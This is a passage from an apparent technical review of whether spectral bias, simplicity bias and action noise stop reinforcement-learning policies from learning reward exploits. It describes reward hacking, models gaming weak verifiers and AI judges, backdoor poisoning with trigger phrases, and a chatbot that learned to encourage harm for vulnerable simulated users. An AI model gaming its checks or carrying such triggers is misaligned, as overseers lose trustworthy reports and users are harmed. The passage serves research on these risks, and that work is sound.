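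Yang and colleagues then changed the input layer to produce Fourier features, which are sines of weighted combinations of the inputs. Nearby states can have quite different sines, so the network can tell them apart more easily. The modified network fitted the toy problem in 400 epochs. On simulated robots, modified networks matched the ordinary ones with a quarter as many updates on a two-legged walker and a sixth as many on a running four-legged robot.

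More updates are not always a practical substitute. When the researchers gave the ordinary network more updates per sample, its performance improved on the walker but collapsed on the four-legged robot. Reinforcement learning often alternates between gathering data and making a limited number of updates, so a value network may stay in the early-stopping regime throughout training.

Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, examined a disagreement about why periodic features help. Yang and colleagues credited high frequencies, while Li and Pathak, working separately with a similar design, credited low ones. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that both designs ended up at similar, high frequencies unless the starting frequencies were extremely high.

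The extra detail made the networks more fragile. When the researchers added moderate noise to the robots' observations, the networks' internal representations moved more than five times as far, on average, as those of ReLU networks. The advantage in reward disappeared, and on some tasks the ReLU networks did better. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restored some of the lost performance.

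*Beyond ReLU* (2025) found a similar trade-off by giving value networks polynomial inputs of different degrees, where a higher degree supplies higher frequencies. Degree 8 produced the best policy on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, degree 4 did well, but performance collapsed at degree 8 because the network fitted noise in its own targets. The usual bias toward coarse patterns can therefore keep a policy from following errors in its value estimates, and the argument about exploits depends on a form of this protection.

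These results mostly concern value networks. Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that, in earlier tests, periodic units helped in the value network but not in the policy network. Running and walking may not require a policy with much fine detail. The results therefore do not show how strongly spectral bias limits a language model trained with GRPO, which uses no value network.

Some policies do need fine detail. In *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning*, Gyenes, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) trained robots to copy human demonstrations using 3D scans of the scene. A robot putting a peg into a socket has to switch abruptly between inserting the peg and repositioning it, although the two scenes look almost the same. The correct policy therefore has to respond to small differences in the scene, even if each movement is smooth. Fourier features raised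 the average score on four real-world tasks from 14.8% to 40.2%. They also helped when the scans contained little fine geometry, so greater sharpness may not explain the whole improvement.

Spectral bias makes networks learn sharp distinctions later, whether those distinctions serve an intended skill, such as inserting a peg, or an exploit. It therefore favours the intended behaviour only where that behaviour is smoother than the exploit. Later experiments on shortcuts show that the exploit is sometimes simpler.

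### Fine detail depends on the inputs

Rahaman and colleagues showed that the shape of the data affects how easily a network learns fine detail. They placed training examples along a closed, flower-shaped curve and trained a network to fit a wave running along it. Adding petals made high-frequency waves easier to learn. A curve with more petals is longer, so neighbouring examples along it lie further apart in the plane, and the network can tell them apart with less fine detail.

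The usual order can even be reversed. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that networks favour the main patterns in their input data, which are often, but not always, low-frequency. The paper analyses an input encoding centred on a chosen frequency and finds that the network learns nearby frequencies before low ones.

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned a complex representation of text, which may include the internal signal that makes the rule about editable test files simple.

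In the theory of Basri and colleagues, learning time is also inversely proportional to the density of training examples nearby. For inputs on a circle, a frequency-10 pattern in a region with 100 times as much data takes about as long to learn as a frequency-1 pattern elsewhere. In one of their demonstrations, the network had learned most of the fine detail in a dense region before it had a good coarse fit in a sparse one.

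This weakens the protection against exploits in common situations and strengthens it against exploits in rare ones. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also affects its own training data. If an exploit leads an agent back to the same kind of state, each success produces more examples there, and the delay shrinks. This feedback is weaker for a coding agent whose developers choose the tasks.

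### Larger models and learned features

The derivation assumes a fixed kernel, but in real networks the kernel changes during training as the internal features change. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) notes that fixed-kernel analyses establish how severe the bias is but offer little guidance on how to change a network of ordinary width to reduce it.

Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a way to follow the modes in networks whose features do change. They trained models with the Llama 2 design on short stories and on predicting the next pixel in small images. Their measure, called spectral position, is

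$$\chi_{\text{pos}} = \sum_k \gamma_k^2\,p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is mode $k$'s share of the total of all eigenvalues and $\gamma_k^2$ is its share of the current error signal. A value near 1 means that the network is learning from its strongest modes, and a value near 0 means that it is learning from very weak ones.

Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, as spectral bias predicts. It levelled off in small models but kept falling in larger ones, so the larger models were learning from weaker modes that the smaller ones could not use. This fits the critics' prediction about scale, but the experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that exploits correspond to weak modes.

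Feature learning helped the networks reach these low values. The researchers froze every layer except the last and compared networks with random frozen layers to networks with pretrained ones. The pretrained networks reached lower values at every size. In fully trained models, the outputs also became more sensitive to changes in the weights, which offset roughly one order of magnitude of the slowdown.

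### Steep directions in trained networks

Adversarial examples show that a trained network can be smooth on average yet very steep in particular directions. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 150,000 pixel values, and changing any one of them by a small amount changes the network's output by 0.01 times that amount. If every value shifts by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by 1.5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.004, nearly 400 times less.

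Rahaman and colleagues' theory allows for this unevenness. They prove that, for a ReLU network with $d$ inputs, the strength of high frequencies $k$ falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction but can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$ in a few. They also trained two identical networks on points along the flower-shaped curve, starting from different random weights. Both classified those points almost perfectly, but their outputs differed widely elsewhere in the plane, so fitting the data smoothly does not guarantee smooth or predictable behaviour away from it.

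If the proxy reward comes from a neural network, it may have steep directions of this kind. An optimizer that follows the network's gradient can find them quickly. A policy that tries random variations will usually miss them, but only because it seldom samples them. Adversarial examples do not show that a policy can easily learn a useful sharp rule, because the steep directions are usually accidents of training and need not match the situations where an exploit would raise the reward.

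### Parity and sudden learning

The even-letters rule is related to parity functions, which have long been a hard test for neural networks. A parity function computes whether an even or odd number of chosen bits are on, so changing any one of those bits reverses the answer.

Suppose each input contains 30 random bits and the answer is the parity of three of them. No single bit or pair of bits gives any information about the answer, so a network that has found two of the right bits still does no better than chance. There are 4,060 possible sets of three. In training, accuracy typically stays near chance for a long time, then rises quickly once the weights on the right bits have grown enough to reinforce one another. This plateau gets much longer as the number of bits in the parity increases.

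The late jump comes from feature learning. A fixed kernel would instead give a slow, steady decline in error. Nikolaou and colleagues occasionally saw sudden drops in spectral position, which they interpret as the network reorganising its features and gaining access to new modes. A long period without progress on a sharp rule is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn it.

A language model may not need to learn to apply the even-letters rule in one pass. If it writes out a running count of the letters before it answers, each step requires only a simple update, and it can use the final count to decide whether to use the word.

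## Experiments on shortcuts and triggers: simple exploits and conditional ones

The even-letters rule is an unusually intricate exploit. Many exploits are simpler than the honest work they replace. If a test suite counts any program that exits early with a success code as a pass, a coding agent could earn full reward by submitting the same line of code for every task. This policy, like always writing "Nietzsche", is about as smooth as possible, whereas an honest repair depends on the details of each repository.

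The one-line exploit is unconditional, because it works in every situation. If some repositories lock their test files, altering the tests is a conditional exploit, because it works only where the files are unlocked. Spectral bias is part of a wider tendency called simplicity bias, which means that training tends to settle on a simple function among those that fit the training data. This should help a network learn unconditional exploits, so the argument that smooth networks miss exploits is most likely to hold for conditional ones.

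Unconditional exploits can earn very high scores. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction and achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark for language models. The researchers supplied that response, but a policy can also learn such an exploit during training. In a run reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the policy collapsed into stock openers such as "Solution", which its AI judge rewarded.

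### Networks that rely on the simplest feature

Much of the early evidence comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, using clues such as a metal token on the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The paper treats reward hacking as the reinforcement-learning form of shortcut learning, and gives the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing.

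Which rule is simplest depends on the network. In a toy experiment, a standard network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image, ignoring their shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used that shortcut. Some shortcuts are high-frequency patterns that people can barely see, so a shortcut need not be smooth in the raw input.

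Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong the preference for simple features can be. They built datasets in which any one of several features was enough to predict the label. One cut on the simplest feature separated the two classes, but a complex feature took four or six cuts because the classes alternated in five or seven bands. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled one feature's values among the examples and left the other features unchanged.

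Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to chance accuracy, while shuffling all the complex features at once had essentially no effect, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple one was removed. In another test, each image showed a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

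In the synthetic tests, the bias only affected which of several equally predictive features the networks used. Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it predicted the label 95% of the time, while every complex feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks continued to rely on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions without learning a complex feature that would have explained them.

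This result suggests that a network may adopt an exploit if it is the simple option, even when honest work would earn slightly more. A network may also settle for honest behaviour when that is simpler, and forgo the last 5% of reward that only an intricate exploit would bring, as the argument about smooth networks requires. However, the experiment that broke the tie used small networks and artificial data. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function in classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. A policy gradient, by contrast, reinforces any sampled action that earns more than the average.

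### Simple exploits in language models

Language models also learn simple patterns first. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) uses simplified copies of a text dataset that preserve interactions among only a limited number of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. Transformers, the standard networks behind language models, stopped improving on interactions among fewer tokens while they were still learning interactions among more.

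The bias can also shape the errors in a proxy reward, since the reward model in RLHF is usually a trained network too. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) explains reward hacking in RLHF as shortcut learning by the reward model, which picks up on features such as length, tone and agreement with the user. Simplicity bias in the reward model is therefore some reason to expect broad flaws, contrary to the premise that extreme exploits are narrow.

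*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies an exploit whose method is simple, although its output varies. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that distinguishes them, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the answer assigns the right direction to each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The researchers detected this by renaming the trains and rechecking the same answer, because renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule.

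GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never used the list. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, used it repeatedly. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 answers that used it in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. They also trained two copies of one base model, one with the weak checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. Only the first copy began to exploit its checker, midway through training.

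Simplicity bias could explain these results, because the same procedure produces a list on every task, whereas an honest answer requires a new discovery each time. Reward could also explain them, because honest attempts fail more often on hard tasks and a complete list always passes the weak checker.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) varied the reward directly. In one task, a model judges whether a short program is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns $b$, because it is not checked. The verdict "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns $pr$ on average. One of their models had $p = 0.735$, so with $r = 1$, honesty earns more than answering "correct" whenever $b$ is below 0.735.

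They trained models with a version of GRPO on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run in which $pr/b$ started above 1 ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Most runs that started well below 1 collapsed into the unchecked verdict, but some that started just below 1 did not, because practice raised the model's success rate. The constant answer was the simplest policy available, but the models did not settle on it when honesty earned more reward, which differs considerably from how Shah's networks behaved.

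The simple answer still had a temporary advantage. "Correct" is the right verdict for a correct program, and an update that reinforces it there also makes it more likely for a buggy one. This is the effect that the neural tangent kernel measures. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that a training step increases honesty when

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1+\kappa,$$

where $\tilde p$ is the current success rate, with more weight on programs for which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the pull from the correct programs. The pull is strong at first and fades as the model becomes consistent on correct programs. Runs just above the threshold accordingly moved towards bluffing before they recovered. On code, honesty fell almost to zero. In one run without any correct programs, it rose from the start.

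An excessive reward for honesty caused the opposite error. At $pr/b = 3$, two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. The networks apparently generalized whichever verdict earned more reward to situations where it was wrong. At least one model still had the information to do better, because after it had collapsed on the logic puzzles, a linear readout of its internal activations, fitted before reinforcement learning, could still identify the true answers.

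Some unconditional exploits are hard to carry out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against AI judges with various biases. In almost every run, the exploit became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after reward hacking took hold. The exception was a run whose judge favoured a tightly structured format. The researchers suspect that their small model, Qwen3-4B, struggled to produce it. The format was equally useful for every prompt, so smoothness across situations would not explain the failure.

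### Exploits that need a trigger

A conditional exploit requires a policy to behave normally on almost all inputs and differently when some cue appears. Belrose and Pope's case against scheming concerned this kind of behaviour. Security researchers deliberately train models to behave this way, and they call the behaviour a backdoor and the cue a trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Among the ordinary training text they hid poisoned documents that began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and to continue normally without it. The attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016%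 of the training text.

The learned condition could be very precise. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Similar-looking phrases did not cause the switch. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Here the training data covered both sides of the boundary, because it also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals.

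These results weaken the argument that an exploit will be learned late because it contributes little to average reward. Diluting the poisoned examples had little effect, probably because normal text seldom contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the response. Further training on clean data slowly eroded the German switch.

The experiments do not show that ordinary training would produce a backdoor by itself. The attacker wrote out the full behaviour and placed it in the data, while a policy in reinforcement learning has to produce an exploit before training can reward it. Souly and colleagues also tested only a few simple behaviours, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive on whether backdoors survive later safety training.

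### Why triggers are easier than parity

Networks learn a trigger rule much more easily than the parity functions related to the even-letters rule. Both involve abrupt changes in output, but they differ in how often those changes occur. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) explains that researchers often measure the simplicity of a transformer's behaviour by its average sensitivity, the expected change in the output when one token changes. Transformers struggle to learn functions with high sensitivity.

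Suppose each input consists of 30 random bits. If the answer is the parity of all 30, changing any bit reverses it. Now suppose the answer is "yes" only when ten particular bits are all on, as with a trigger. Changing a random bit changes the answer only if it is one of the ten, which has probability 1/3, and the other nine are already on, which has probability 1/512. The answer therefore changes about once in 1,536 tries. A single bit can still reverse the trigger rule's answer, but only on the few inputs where at least nine of the ten bits are on.

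*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result for transformers with random weights. If the inputs are long enough, the network almost certainly has some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, while a rule with a long trigger has many. The paper infers that transformers are very unlikely to generalise to parity-like functions after training, though its proof covers only the random initial weights.

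A transformer also first converts each token into a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) suggests that transformers may therefore combine a mapping of any complexity from tokens to embeddings with a bias towards simple functions of those embeddings. A single unusual token can have a distinctive embedding, so the network may not need to learn a finely detailed function to detect it.

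Experiments on language models with planted triggers found a similar pattern. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They poisoned some of the data so that a rare string such as "cf", or a particular sentence, always led to the same label. On inputs with the trigger, the network's output was almost entirely low-frequency, with a high-frequency share typically about a hundredth as large as on ordinary reviews. The network also learned the trigger much faster than the intended task.

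Wu and colleagues analysed inputs with and without the trigger separately, so they did not measure the abrupt change between the two groups. A low frequency is expected among the triggered inputs, because they all have the same correct label. *ProtegoFed* (2026) finds poisoned data using the same contrast between a backdoor's many-to-one mapping and the many-to-many mapping of normal tasks. The speed of learning is stronger evidence than the frequency, because the network had to detect the trigger while learning to classify ordinary reviews.

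### Conditions that nobody planted

Networks can also learn a condition that their trainers did not intend. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. In one version, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. This model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful, although the training data contained only recipes.

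They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. With only 20% insecure code, the rate reached 22.3% when a prompt asked the model to format its answer as a Python string. The model learned a broader condition than the pattern in the data, as one would expect from a bias towards simple functions. That bias did not remove the harmful behaviour, and standard tests missed most of it.

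Dubiński and colleagues still supplied the bad examples, but in *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models found an exploit through reinforcement learning. They used it almost every time the prompt contained a sentence from training, and almost never when it was missing. But the sentence was present throughout training, so the models never had to tell the two situations apart to earn reward.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide a better test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a therapy chatbot for simulated users. Some users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged harmful habits such as drug use, while the others rewarded sound advice. In each round, the current model produced responses, and training made those with good feedback more likely and those with bad feedback less likely.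 Nobody gave the model examples of the exploit. It had already gone through safety training and almost never encouraged harm at the start.

When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and treat the rest appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. This fits the critics' prediction that a policy will learn when an exploit is rewarded if it can detect the cue. However, the cue was easy to detect because the background text for the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect reportedly persisted without this description, but all the users were simulated.

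### Which exploits the bias delays

The effect of simplicity bias therefore depends on how complicated the exploit is compared with doing the task as intended, and on whether the network already represents the cue.

| Kind of exploit | Likely effect of simplicity bias | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same simple method works everywhere | Favours the exploit, although reward can outweigh the bias | Shah and colleagues; Bottman and Oblomkov |
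| It works only with a cue that the network can easily detect | Delays it little | Souly and colleagues; Williams and colleagues |
| It works only for an intricate combination of details, as in parity | Delays it greatly, perhaps indefinitely | Research on the sensitivity of transformers |
| The starting policy almost never produces it | Has no direct effect | The rare format in rubric-based training |

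The bias's effect on a conditional exploit also depends on which behaviour is the exception. If a coding agent can edit the test files in nine out of ten repositories, honest work is the exception, so the bias would make the agent slower to learn to repair bugs in the repositories where those files are locked.

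## Policy gradients on narrow peaks: theory and robot-control experiments

Spectral bias does little to stop a policy from learning an exploit that is narrow only in action, such as writing one rewarded word after every prompt. In robot control, random noise in the robot's actions creates a different kind of smoothing that works against such exploits. This smoothing would remain even if the network could learn any function instantly.

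A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as the force to apply at each joint. The network outputs a best guess for each number. Training adds random noise to these guesses so the robot tries slightly different actions, and the policy gradient can reinforce the better ones. The noise usually follows a bell curve, with about two thirds of the samples falling within one standard deviation, $s$, of the best guess.

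### Averaging over nearby actions

When the best guess is $\mu$, the robot almost never takes exactly the action $\mu$. Training therefore increases the average reward of the actions around it. For a single situation and a single action number, that average is

$$\bar Q_s(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\,Q(\mu+s\varepsilon)\,\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

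Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that this average obeys the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a metal rod:

$$\frac{\partial \bar Q}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 \bar Q}{\partial \mu^2}, \qquad t = s^2.$$

The reward for each action corresponds to the starting temperature at a point on the rod, and the averaged reward is the temperature there after a time $s^2$. A tiny hot spot cools quickly because its heat spreads to neighbouring points, while a broad warm region barely changes.

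The noise multiplies the height of a wave with frequency $k$ by $e^{-2\pi^2 s^2k^2}$. With $s = 0.1$, a wave that completes one cycle per unit of action keeps 82% of its height. A wave with three cycles keeps 17%, and one with ten cycles keeps about three billionths. Fixed action noise changes what training maximizes, so further training does not bring the lost detail back, whereas spectral bias only delays the learning of fine detail.

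Suppose the reward has a bell-shaped peak of height $H$ and standard deviation $w$. At the centre of the peak, the averaged reward is

$$\frac{H\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}.$$

When $s = 0.1$, a spike of height 10 and width 0.01 has the same averaged reward, 0.995, as a hill of height 1 and width 1. A policy on the hill would therefore gain nothing by moving to the spike.

The spike does much worse when each action consists of more numbers. If an action has ten numbers and all of them must be right, the factor $w/\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$ applies ten times. The table gives the averaged reward at the centre of each peak for several levels of noise.

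| Noise width $s$ | Spike, one number | Hill, one number | Spike, ten numbers | Hill, ten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | about $10^{-9}$ | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.999 | about $10^{-6}$ | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 8.94 | 1.00 | 3.28 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

When an action is a single number and $s = 0.1$, a policy centred on the spike samples an action within 0.01 of the spike's centre about 8% of the time. When an action has ten numbers, all ten land that close about once in 100 billion tries. A policy with this much noise will therefore almost never sample an exploit that requires a robot to set ten joints very precisely, even if the policy is already centred on it.

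Noise can also make a spike easier to find. When the action is a single number and there is no noise, the slope of the reward 0.1 away from the spike is only about $10^{-18}$. Noise of 0.1 spreads the spike out and raises the slope at that distance to about 6. The policy can then move towards the spike, although it earns less there than it would without noise.

### The hopper and the quadrotor

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why policy gradients work at all on some control problems. The team's earlier paper, *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023), proves that the total reward can be too jagged to have a gradient. This can happen when small differences between two runs grow faster than the discount factor shrinks the importance of later steps.

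In one of their examples, a single number grows by a fixed factor at each step until it reaches 1, and the cost at each step is the number's current size. Suppose the number grows by 10% per step and each step's cost counts 1% less than the one before. If the number starts at exactly 0, the total cost is 0. If it starts at one millionth, it reaches 1 after 145 steps, and the total cost is about 26 out of a possible 100.

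In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, to stand still. The controller was a two-layer network, and the reward penalised any departure from a balanced position. They did five runs at each of four fixed noise levels.

| Noise width | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Failed, because the averaged reward was still jagged |
| 0.05 | Learned to stand |
| 0.5 | Trained stably |
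| 5 | Failed, because the noise blurred away the solution |

The two noise levels that worked differ by a factor of ten, so the noise did not need fine tuning. Training with noise of 0.05 also moved the policy from a jagged region of the landscape into a smooth one, where the hopper's motion was stable.

Their experiment with a simulated quadrotor drone comes closer to a narrow optimum. The drone moved in a vertical plane and had two propellers. If their thrusts differ even slightly while it hovers, it begins to tip over. The researchers used a standard method from control theory to calculate the best linear controller, then started training from it. The noise width was 0.1, about 2% of the thrust each propeller needs to hover. Performance dropped after one round of updates and did not recover during the 50 rounds of training.

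Wang and colleagues explain that the reward around the best controller forms a spike, which the noise filters out. Their update rule may also have contributed, because it rescaled every gradient to the same length and so moved the weights by a fixed distance even when the estimated gradient was mostly random error. On a spike, such a step could sharply lower the reward even if the noise had not changed the location of the best policy.

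The optimum that training lost was also the intended behaviour. Balancing a quadrotor and using a delicate exploit can both require getting several numbers exactly right, and action noise penalises both when they do. The noise protects against exploits only when the intended solution tolerates more error than the exploit does.

### When the noise shrinks

Many methods adjust the noise during training. In *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018), Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues had already derived the heat-equation link between noise and curvature and used it as a training rule. Under this rule, the noise grows where the averaged reward curves upwards, as in a valley, and shrinks where it curves downwards, as on a peak.

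One experiment tested the rule on a problem where the action is a single number and there are two peaks, with the policy starting on the lower one. The policy's noise first shrank, then grew as the policy crossed the region between the peaks, and finally fell almost to zero on the higher peak. A deterministic method, which follows the slope of its value network only at the current action, stayed near the lower peak. Its exploration had reached the higher peak, so its value network had information about that peak, but the slope at the current action did not lead there.

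Shrinking the noise restores the reward of a narrow peak that the policy has already reached, but it makes distant peaks harder to discover. In the earlier example, reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the averaged reward of a policy centred on the spike from 0.995 to 7.07, so training strongly favours the reduction. A policy on the hill gains only 0.005 from the same change and becomes less likely to find the spike, because its samples cover a smaller area.

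Wang and colleagues prove that if training can adjust both the best guess and the noise, a policy with some noise left is never at a strict local maximum of the averaged reward in a single situation. Some slight change always improves it or leaves it equally good, so any strict maximum that training reaches has no noise. The result does not extend to a whole network, because a change that helps in one situation may hurt in another. They also warn that reducing noise amounts to running the heat equation backwards, which is unstable, so two almost identical averaged landscapes can lead to very different policies as the noise falls.

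Practitioners also often train a policy with noise and then switch the noise off for use. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, analyse the trade-off in how much noise to use. Less noise makes the training objective closer to the policy's final performance, but it also slows learning and can leave the policy stuck on a poor local optimum. Their guarantees cover only noise of a fixed size and assume that reward changes gradually with the action. Switching the noise off after training does not change the policy's mean action, so a policy that has settled on a broad optimum stays there.

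Studies of other tasks suggest that adjustable noise works better than fixed noise. In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025) trained networks to directly control all four motors of a simulated quadcopter. When each flight started close to the target, both a deterministic and a stochastic policy learned to hover there with no lasting error. Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes find a policy that depends on a narrow balance between motors.

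When flights could start from a much larger area, the deterministic policy with added noise of 0.2 reached a good score and then deteriorated. Noise of 0.5 made the decline worse. A policy that tuned its own randomness did better, but it also declined after its peak when the researchers added fixed noise. The best run used tuned randomness and no added noise. This agrees with the theory that fixed noise can spoil a precise solution, although Mahran and colleagues describe the decline as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills as it learns from new experience.

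*Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) also compares fixed and adaptive noise, using simulators that can calculate how reward changes with each action. Fixed noise often led to faster gains at first, but progress could then stall. Adaptive noise consistently did better than fixed noise or no noise.

### Narrow peaks in the value estimate

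*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) warns that a deterministic policy can overfit narrow peaks in its value network's estimates. Once the policy learns to choose an overrated action, the method uses that action to estimate the value of earlier states, so the error spreads. This concern is the opposite of what the argument that smooth networks miss exploits implies, which is that policies will overlook narrow peaks.

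Their method, TD3, uses a remedy similar to action noise. When it calculates a training target for the value network, it adds a small random amount to the policy's next action. Over many samples, the target reflects the value of a small range of actions, so a narrow error has less effect. A neural network already tends to give similar actions similar values, but they found it useful to enforce this explicitly.

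Each part of TD3 was tested by removing it. Without the smoothing, the average score fell by 28% on the hopper, 12% on a two-legged walker, 6% on a running robot called HalfCheetah and less than 1% on the four-legged Ant. Another part of TD3 takes the lower of two value estimates, which counters overestimates of any width. Removing that part cut the score by 44% on the hopper and 80% on Ant, though the score on HalfCheetah rose slightly. This suggests that narrow peaks were probably a real problem but a smaller one than overestimation in general, although the experiment did not measure the width of the errors directly.

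In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) made standard robot tasks harder by restricting them so that only actions inside certain spherical regions had any effect. The value estimate then had many separate peaks, and a policy trained with TD3 often settled on a low one and failed to reach higher-value actions.

To find better actions, they trained several policies in sequence. Each later policy used an altered value estimate, in which every action worse than the best one found so far was raised to that best action's value. This removed lower peaks that could trap the policy. After training a three-policy system until it performed well, they removed the two extra policies and kept the value network. Performance dropped sharply, so the remaining policy had failed to find the best actions even with a very good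 value estimate. On the ordinary versions of the robot tasks, a single policy did not get stuck, and the extra ones made little difference.

Jain and colleagues also removed TD3's smoothing, because neighbouring actions in their tasks could have very different values, and this was one of the changes that helped most. Smoothing therefore helped when the narrow peaks were mostly errors, but hurt when they were real features of the task.

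The findings of Fujimoto and of Jain are consistent because a deterministic policy follows the local slope. In the example with a one-dimensional action, the spike's slope is about 271 at a distance of 0.02 and practically zero at 0.1, so a policy will climb the spike from the nearer point but not from the farther one. A deterministic policy can therefore overfit a narrow error near its current action and still miss a much higher peak elsewhere. A learned value estimate makes overfitting more likely because its errors change during training, and new ones can appear near the policy's current action.

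Whether a policy misses an exploit therefore depends heavily on how far the exploit is from the policy's current behaviour, as well as on how narrow it is. A larger network may not help the policy reach distant peaks. Jain and colleagues note that large networks have many ways around poor solutions in weight space, but the task and its reward determine the landscape over actions. This kind of amortization gap could persist as networks grow, though it would affect legitimate solutions and exploits alike.

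### Smoothing and all-or-nothing rewards

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) builds the averaging into the definition of value. It begins with a toy task in which the action is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is 1 if the action is within a small distance of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An ordinary value network learned an irregular value function with erratic slopes. When Na and Lee defined the value of each state as an average over noisy actions, the network represented the rewarded region more clearly.

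They then compared the two approaches on seven robot tasks. When they changed the reward to rise in steps, smoothing raised the average score on six of the seven. The walker's score rose from about 13 to 80, while the humanoid's fell from 580 to 144. With the usual gradual rewards, smoothing lowered the score on five of the seven. Each result is an average over only five runs, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

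Na and Lee also prove a limit on how much the smoothing can distort the estimated values. For a single decision with $m$ action numbers, the distortion is at most

$$s\,\sqrt{m}\,L,$$

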